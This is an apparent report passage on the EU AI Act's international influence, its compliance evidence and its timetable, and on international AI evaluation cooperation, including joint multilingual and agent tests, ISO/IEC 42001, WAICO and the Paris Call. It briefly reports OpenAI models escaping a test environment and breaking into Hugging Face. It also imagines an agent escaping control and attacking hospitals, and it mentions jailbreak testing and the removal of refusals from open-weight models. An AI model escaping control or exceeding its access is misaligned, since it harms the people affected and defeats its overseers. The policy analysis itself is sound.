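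For example, suppose Europe is worth 40 to a developer. Complying there costs 5, and extending the changes to the rest of the world costs another 3.

| Choice | Net value if a separate version costs 6 | Net value if a separate version costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant product everywhere | 32 | 32 |
| Compliant version for Europe only | 29 | 34 |
| Leave Europe | 0 | 0 |

The developer offers one product worldwide only if a separate version costs more than 3. Siegmann and Anderljung expected separate versions to be expensive when a rule affects an early stage of development, because the company has to maintain two systems from that point on. Developers can add a label to AI-generated pictures at the end of development, and software can switch it off by country.

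### The data protection precedent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in application since May 2018, produced both effects, though unevenly. Microsoft extended the GDPR's main rights to consumers worldwide. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, so the GDPR no longer covered them. Both companies had global products and faced the same fines, so the conditions for a Brussels effect did not determine how either would respond.

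Many governments followed Europe on privacy. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) cites a study that found strong signs of European influence on privacy standards in other countries, whose governments wanted market access and political favour. ITIF objects that people in those countries had no vote on the rules. But in return, the EU lets companies send personal data without extra safeguards to countries whose data protection it judges adequate, including Japan and South Korea.

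Enforcement took longer. South Africa passed its data protection law in 2013, and its regulator issued its first fine in 2023. Brazil's regulator also issued its first fine that year, charging a small company 14,400 reais (about $3,000). Fines of that size would not worry a large technology company, but regulators can also order a company to stop using data.

European regulators have had trouble enforcing their rules against companies that don't need the European market. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, about €90 million in total for collecting Europeans' photographs. Clearview replied that it did no business in the EU and that the law did not apply to it. In the compliance rule *d + π·m > k*, *π* was high because the regulators had caught the breach, but the penalty *m* was small in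 practice because Clearview had few European assets or sales to lose.

### What the AI Act asks of model developers

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit, and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series. Nagrath (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* that the Act covers providers anywhere in the world whose models or systems reach users in the EU.

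Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, list four duties for developers of general-purpose models:

- keep technical documentation of the model
- give usage information to companies that build on it
- have a copyright policy that respects owners who opt out of data mining
- publish a summary of the training data

Free open-source models need only the last two, unless they pose "systemic risk". Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can enforce this evaluation norm with fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

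A model falls into the systemic-risk class automatically if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is

*C = 6·N·D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text and *D* the number of pieces it trained on. DeepSeek V3, the Chinese model behind R1, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces, so *C* is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate a smaller model, but the automatic rule can miss an efficient developer whose models are nearly as capable as its rivals'.

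A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, tells developers how to meet these duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission then focuses on checking that they follow it. They lose that benefit for any chapter they reject, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

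About 26 companies signed the code at first, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list. The Act still binds those companies if they offer models in Europe, so they have to show compliance another way.

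### Standards and the new timetable

European technical standards would give companies more legal certainty than the code does. The AI Act sets goals, such as managing risk, and leaves the details to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU publishes a reference to their standard in its Official Journal, a company that meets the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator assumes it complies with the matching part of the law unless there is evidence to the contrary. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to prove compliance another way.

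Harmonised standards could lead suppliers to adopt a safety norm almost automatically, because following a finished standard is usually cheaper than arguing with a regulator. But the standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

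Missing standards were one reason that EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, in a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for developers of those models; chatbots must tell users they are AI; labels on AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks for content systems already on the market before August; new bans added in 2026 |
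| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |

Critics of the Act also disliked the amendments. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real because the EU postponed demanding rules without fixing them.

### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote before ChatGPT was released, when the Act was still a proposal. They expected both effects for parts of it, and expected the EU to have more influence than the US or China. Their strongest prediction was that large American companies would sell compliant high-risk systems outside Europe. They estimated that the high-risk rules would cover 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market, and thought the effect was most likely for medical devices, some software for managing workers,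 and certain legal technology. They expected less of an effect for credit scoring and government uses, where suppliers already adapt products to each country.

Nobody can test that prediction yet, because the rules for worker management start to apply in December 2027 and those for medical devices in August 2028. A company could prepare early, but another change to the law might make that work useless.

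They were less sure about general-purpose models, which the original proposal did not regulate separately. They suggested that developers might build some EU requirements into their models so that customers could sell compliant products. The final Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied for more than a year and are so far the best test of the de facto effect.

### Have developers changed what they do?

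The most favourable evidence comes from company disclosures. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Of the companies that cited the Act, 47 percent had their headquarters outside the EU. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* treats the analysis as a sign that the Brussels Effect may not be over.

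Only 13 percent of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53 percent of those cited the Act. Of these roughly 205 companies, about 96 were outside the EU, or 3 percent of the sample. Many of those 96 presumably sell in Europe and have to comply there. A company's citing the Act is also weak evidence of how its products work. Only 12.4 percent of companies worldwide had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

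Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face for mentions of the Act up to September 2026 and found them in 1,394 of more than 4.2 million description pages, or 0.033 percent. Most were short statements that the model complied or that users were responsible for complying, and developers rarely explained how they had complied. The count probably understates the Act's influence, because many small models fall outside its main duties and a developer can comply without naming the law.

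The search found one clear change. The owner of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 stopped supporting them, partly to prepare for the Act. This affected users everywhere, although anyone who already had a copy could keep using it.

The largest American developers have gone further. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. But OpenAI had published a framework for testing dangerous abilities in December 2023, and Anthropic had published one three months earlier, both before the Act became law. The code seems to have turned existing practice at these companies into a commitment the Commission can check. That still matters, because a company can abandon a purely voluntary policy when competition increases.

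American rules now push developers in the same direction as the EU AI Act. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes a "New California Effect". In September 2026, six American companies, including Meta and xAI, promised the White House independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It is therefore hard to tell how much of American companies' safety testing is due to the EU AI Act.

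Some of the Act's duties help people outside Europe even if the developer wants to comply only in Europe. Anyone can read a published summary of training data. If a developer tests a model for the European market and repairs a dangerous flaw in its weights, every country that gets the same weights benefits. But incident reports go to European officials, and a ministry in Kenya has no right to see them.

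Chinese developers show little sign of a similar change. None of the large ones has signed the code, and China's own labelling rules for AI content took effect eleven months before Europe's. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that chatbot providers' privacy policies still used GDPR terms, but only Mistral's cited the AI Act. That was before the Commission could fine anyone under the new rules for models, and companies would not normally describe safety tests in a privacy policy.

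### Separate versions and withheld products

Companies can also keep European rules from affecting their products elsewhere. The Brussels Times describes American firms that redesigned only their European services or challenged EU rules in court. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images, released in 2024, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Tencent's licence for its HunyuanVideo model excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea. Writing such a clause takes almost no work, and users elsewhere get the product unchanged.

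A developer that gives its models away loses little revenue by withholding them from Europe, much less than a company that sells subscriptions to European businesses would. This helps explain why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code while Meta, which was releasing open-weight models, did not, though Meta also objected to the code's content.

A licence also does not keep the model out of Europe. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights. Regulators can use market access as leverage over a hosted service, an app store or a company with European customers, but they have much less leverage over a file already on thousands of computers.

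### Which governments copied the Act

CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* argues that few countries have copied the Act. Britain has preferred guidance for each sector, and Australia and New Zealand rely on existing consumer and data laws. Other countries have adopted some of the Act's structure but left out many of its duties.

| Country | Status | What resembles the AI Act | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
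| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Extra duties for "high-impact" uses; labels on AI-generated content | No compulsory outside audit; fines of at most 30 million won |
| Vietnam | In force since 1 March 2026 | Risk levels; conformity assessment for high-risk systems | Strong emphasis on building a national AI industry |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024; still in Congress in May 2026 | Risk levels, banned uses and fines based on revenue | Lower maximum fine; payment for authors whose work trains AI |
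| Japan | Law passed in 2025 | Very little | Relies on guidance and cooperation, without fines |
| Canada | Bill died in January 2025 | Duties for "high-impact" systems | Never became law |

South Korea's law shows why similar wording can have very different effects. Its top fine is worth roughly €20,000. If a safety assessment costs €1 million and brings the developer no other benefit, the fine alone would not justify it even if inspectors caught every breach. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of €600 million, so a chance of detection just above one in 600 would justify the same assessment. Korean officials can also order a company to fix a product, which may cost more than the fine, but legislators plainly meant the law to be lighter than the EU's.

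Similarity does not prove copying, either. The International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI* says the EU, Brazil and South Korea share a risk-based approach, in which duties rise with the possible harm, but regulators of medicines and aircraft used this approach long before the AI Act. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* questions whether the Korean and Japanese measures really follow Europe, since both concentrate on innovation and avoid the Act's stricter requirements. The table suggests that the Act had some influence on Vietnam and Brazil, where several of its features appear together, and very little on Japan.

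*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) compares the Brussels effect with another possibility, in which the Act is one approach among several and governments learn from one another. The second possibility fits these laws better so far. The AI Act also lacks a close equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions, so copying it does not automatically give a country's companies easier access to the European market. That access is one of the strongest reasons to copy the GDPR. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (Mok, 2025) adds that many governments want their own AI models and companies, which makes them more cautious about rules that could slow domestic developers.

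### Delay and American pressure

The American government has openly opposed the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Nagrath argues that the Act's costs fall mostly on American firms, the leading suppliers to Europe, and could weaken them against China. Those costs are real, but Chinese suppliers in Europe have the same duties, and open-weight developers from either country can use the exemption.

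American pressure probably added to the case for delay, but European companies and governments had also complained, and the standards were unfinished. The EU kept the duties that matter most to American model developers on schedule. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office would begin enforcing them on August 2, including measures against cyberattacks and loss of human control. The delay weakened the rules for high-risk uses, where Siegmann and Anderljung had expected the strongest effect abroad. A government in Asia or Latin America now has no working European example to copy, and may reasonably wait until 2028 to see whether the rules are practical.

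### Who does the checking

The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. When OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the Act's duties applied. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. In an open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories warned that the most demanding duties still rely on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself.

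A poorer country that copies the AI Act will probably find it harder to enforce than the EU does. Its inspectors must be able to tell whether a company chose a test that could reveal a model's dangers, and whether the model it tested is the one on sale. The country would have to train people to do this, and if it pays them civil service salaries, it may lose them to the companies they inspect.

Smaller regulators could still use Europe's work by requiring a developer to hand over the risk assessment it has already prepared for the Commission, which would be little extra work for the developer. But they would need the developer's cooperation or a local law, and they would have to separately test any changes a local company had made to the model.

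## Joint testing and international standards for AI

A government with too few inspectors to examine a foreign AI model can share the work with other governments. A network for this purpose launched in November 2024 with ten founding members. The United States belongs to the network but China does not, so joint tests cover Chinese models only if its members choose to include them.

### Ten institutes without China

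The network grew out of the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where governments signed a statement on cooperation in AI safety science. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists the founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement and might have joined, but the last place went to Kenya, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*.

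The United States was the first chair. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2024) reported that members would start with AI-generated content, testing of large general-purpose models, and risk assessment.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The American institute had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier.

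The narrower purpose makes cooperation easier because governments that disagree about regulating AI can still agree on how to measure it. But an evaluation norm also covers what happens after a bad result, and the network leaves that to each government.

China had not signed the Seoul statement. In February 2025 it launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. That June, the Carnegie Endowment found that the association mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear to be set up to test advanced models. Other Chinese institutes do test models, so a lack of skill does not explain China's absence.

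Secrecy is a more lasting obstacle. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains information that would help someone make one, and no member would readily share that with a rival government. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed three separate tracks for writing standards to address this: one for the governments that had signed the Seoul summit's declaration, one that added China, and one open to every country. The network's joint tests have included governments from the first group and Kenya, but not China.

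### Three joint tests

The network's first three exercises were meant to improve testing methods more than to rank models.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | English and others | Academic knowledge, answering from a supplied text without inventing facts, and use of several languages |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu | More than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks |
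| July 2025 | Several open and closed models | English and others, including Kiswahili | Agents that might leak private information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks |

American, British and Singaporean teams ran the first exercise. They found that small differences in method, including how each team hosted the model, could change the scores.

Singapore and Japan announced the second exercise's results in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety*. The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. Testers used another AI model to grade the answers, then had people check them. The model and the people sometimes disagreed, more often in some languages than in others.

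The teams concluded that translators need to adapt questions to local conditions as well as language. For example, a question about a scam is less useful in Kiswahili if it refers to a payment system that nobody in Kenya uses. They also recommended clearer instructions for graders, because two careful graders can disagree about whether a vague reply to a criminal counts as help.

The third exercise tested agents. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyberattack tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Nine members took part, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States among them.

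Agents are harder to grade than chatbots. If an agent was supposed to refuse to email a customer's bank details and no email went out, it may have refused, or it may have tried to send them but used the email program incorrectly. Only the refusal is safe, so a grader has to read the record of every step to tell which happened.

Members later began writing down what they had learned. They met in Seoul to continue this work and published a document on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

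### Why laboratories get different scores

Two laboratories can test the same model honestly and report very different results. One reason is the number of attempts they allow. If a model succeeds at a hacking task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* tries is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If an AI system has a 20 percent chance of success on each independent try, a laboratory that allows one try reports a success rate of 20 percent, and a laboratory that allows ten reports 89 percent. Both figures are correct, but the ten-try figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the one-try figure is more relevant to a company whose agent gets one chance to do a job.

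The grader can also distort the result. Suppose a share *r* of a model's answers are harmful, and the grader catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. The laboratory then reports

*s·r + f·(1 − r)*

Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are harmful in both English and Kiswahili. A grader that catches 90 percent of harmful answers in English and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones reports a harmful rate of 10.8 percent. If it catches only half of the harmful answers in Kiswahili, with the same rate of false flags, it reports 6.8 percent. The model behaves equally badly in both languages but looks more than a third safer in Kiswahili. A ministry in Nairobi relying on that figure would underestimate the harm, which is a good reason to involve Kenyan testers.

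Hosting can affect scores because operators often store a model's weights less precisely to save memory, which can change its answers. The wording of instructions, the tools an agent may use and the time it gets to work can also affect scores. Scores also vary by chance. A model that can solve half of all possible tasks of some kind will usually solve between 40 and 60 of a random sample of 100.

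### Agreed methods as a compatibility standard

Laboratories that record these settings and use the same ones can combine their results. A shared testing method becomes more useful to each laboratory as others adopt it, a network effect that most safety norms lack. A shared method also saves developers from running a slightly different test for every country. The same advantage helped GSMA's telecom security scheme spread among Chinese and Western suppliers.

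Sharing the cost of a test can make testing worthwhile even without a penalty. Suppose a test costs 3 and brings a country a benefit *d* of 1. With no penalty, the compliance rule reduces to *d > k*, so the country does not test. If ten countries split the cost and each spends another 0.5 on checking the test in its own language, *k* falls to 0.8 for each country and testing becomes worthwhile for all of them.

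But a common testing method does not make it easier to act on the results. A government that delays a popular model still annoys the model's users and supplier, even if many laboratories agree that the model is dangerous. Testing methods may therefore spread between rival AI stacks while each government still decides for itself what to do with the results.

If the ten countries publish their results, an eleventh can use them without paying for the tests. That is good for safety, but it gives each of the ten a reason to leave the testing to the others. If they also publish the questions, developers can train their models to pass. Testers can agree on a procedure and keep the questions secret, but then everyone else has to trust them, and the Chinese government is unlikely to trust a secret American test.

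### ISO/IEC 42001

The United States and China already write AI standards together in SC 42, a joint committee that ISO and IEC set up in 2017. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides its secretariat. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, and its first chair, Wael William Diab, was then a senior director at Huawei.

Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses. The organisation has to assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people, keep records and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must state which it applies and explain why it leaves out the others.

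Certification is a form of conformity assessment. An auditor first reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and examines a sample of records to see whether the organisation does what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. It may cover only some of a company's products, so buyers need to check its scope.

Suppose a developer has a policy of testing every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The auditor can check that staff ran the test, that a manager saw the result and that the company followed its own rules. The auditor does not repeat the test or judge whether the questions were hard enough. The company itself decides what score is too dangerous, so it could release a very dangerous model and keep its certificate, provided it had assessed the risk and followed its procedures.

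The certificate is still useful to a buyer, because a company with good records can usually find out which version of a model caused an accident and who approved it. But a ministry would be wrong to treat the certificate as proof that a model is safe.

The standard has spread in both the United States and China. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and China published a national version in 2024. Elsewhere, the Indian company Infosys was certified in 2024, and Australia adopted it as a national standard. The standard probably spread so easily across the US-China divide because it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. The EU wanted more specific requirements, so its standards bodies are writing their own standards for the AI Act.

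### China's institutions

China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan called for a system for testing and evaluating risks, the sharing of information about threats, and more work on standards through the ITU, ISO and IEC. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). That November, President Xi Jinping said he hoped the organization would lead to cooperation on governance rules and technological standards, according to Xinhua reporting republished by Fudan University.

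On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African states, signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of the month (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

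WAICO had 38 founding members by November, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement establishing it, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The organisation is still being set up. It will have a council to make decisions, a secretariat to carry them out and a headquarters in Shanghai, but it has no testing programme comparable to the institute network's.

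*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a group of communications agencies in former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards and making AI systems work together among the organisation's functions. But its first priority is to help developing countries acquire AI through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It also plans to match countries that need AI with suppliers. A Chinese state broadcaster's report, republished in 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), assured governments that membership would not place unnecessary limits on their AI development.

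That offer matches what many governments want. The United Nations collected more than 1,500 written submissions before it held its first global dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A government that mainly wants data centres and trained engineers has little reason to prefer a network that offers testing methods.

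China is also working on testing outside WAICO. At an ITU summit that month, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools and skills, as Tanner and colleagues describe. In ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a working group had already listed test environments, data requirements and reproducibility among the priorities for cooperation. The institute network covers much the same subjects. If the two groups settle on different methods, a developer might pass one set of tests and fail the other, and third countries would have to decide which results to believe.

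CEIAS, a Central European think tank, suggests that Chinese norms may spread through infrastructure and models rather than documents. The evidence on open-weight models only partly supports this, because users can remove a model's trained refusals. CEIAS also argues that WAICO could make AI safer by encouraging stricter testing of Chinese models. This is possible, but WAICO's members have not agreed to encourage such testing, and a promise to avoid unnecessary limits suggests they may not.

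SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. Members have not had to choose a side so far, and a country can send officials to two sets of meetings more easily than it can run trains on two gauges. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the institute network. Kazakhstan helped found WAICO and has also joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative.

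### The Paris Call and the US–China dialogue

In November 2026, France tried to gather governments and companies around a common approach to testing. Signers of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security promised to build a shared framework for evaluating the most advanced models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and keep them in a public repository. The text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), gives the institute network a role in making methods and results comparable.

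Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to be able to shut down models they control. They also acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models, but did not commit to a particular remedy.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The French group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so signers could all publish comparable results and still disagree about which models are too dangerous to release.

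Stanciuc counted six governments and ten companies among the declaration's signers. The Dutch government lists nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The declaration remains open to new signers, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*.

The declaration could affect Chinese models even without China's signature, because Hugging Face signed it and distributes Qwen and DeepSeek as well as Llama on its website. If Hugging Face showed standard test results on each model's page, people in any country would see them before downloading. The declaration does not require it to do so.

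The United States and China are also discussing AI directly. In September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that they had agreed to hold talks, and the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

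| Institution | United States | China | Role in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute network | Member | Not a member | Develops common methods and runs joint tests |
| ISO and IEC committee | Member | Member | Writes voluntary standards |
| WAICO | Not a member | Founder | May harmonise standards; no joint tests yet |
| Paris Call | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signers promised comparable, public results |
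| US–China dialogue | Takes part | Takes part | Incident channel; no joint tests announced |

A channel for reporting AI incidents between the United States and China needs less trust than joint testing, because neither government would have to show the other its secret tests. If an American AI agent escaped its developer's control and began attacking Chinese hospitals, Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that this was an accident. But the channel would serve only those two governments, so a country such as Kenya would have no right to a warning about a model it had bought from either side.

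### What Singapore does for itself

Singapore, with about six million people, is too small to force changes on a developer by threatening to close its market, so it has tried to make testing cheap and useful. In 2022 its Infocomm Media Development Authority introduced AI Verify, which combines software tests with questions about how a company manages its AI, and in 2023 it made the software free for anyone to use and alter. Moonshot, a second toolkit, for language models, followed in 2024. The authority also published guides that match AI Verify's questions to ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk framework, so a company can use the same evidence for all three.

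Singapore has its own reason to want tests that treat American and Chinese models alike. Its national programme for Southeast Asian languages, SEA-LION, has built models on Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

In late 2024 the authority invited people from nine Asian countries, including China, to test four models for cultural bias, in both English and their own languages. Testing for bias involves much less secret information than testing for bioweapons risks, which probably made it easier to include Chinese participants.

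A pilot in 2025 paired 17 organisations that used AI with 16 companies that test it. The pairs examined finished products, such as tools for hospitals and banks, because a model's general score does not show whether it will summarise a patient's records correctly. A third country can do this testing whichever supplier it has chosen. The work requires people who know the language and the job more than it requires powerful computers.

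Severe dangers are harder for a small country to test for. The American institute has agreements to test models from five leading American companies before release, according to Tanner and colleagues, and most governments have no such agreements. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model more thoroughly than a hosted one, since they can run it without the developer's filters and even retrain it to see what it could do. Third countries can therefore often test Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, more thoroughly than American ones, though by the time the weights are available to them, anyone else can download them too.

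Governments can put some pressure on AI suppliers by making a test a condition of purchase. A health ministry could refuse to sign a contract until the supplier's product passes a test in the local language. A supplier that didn't pass would lose only that contract, but the penalty *m* grows if neighbouring governments require the same test. Indonesia and Malaysia belong to WAICO, and Singapore belongs to the institute network. If all three required a common test, American and Chinese suppliers would both have to take it to sell to them, even if neither the United States nor China joined the other's institution.
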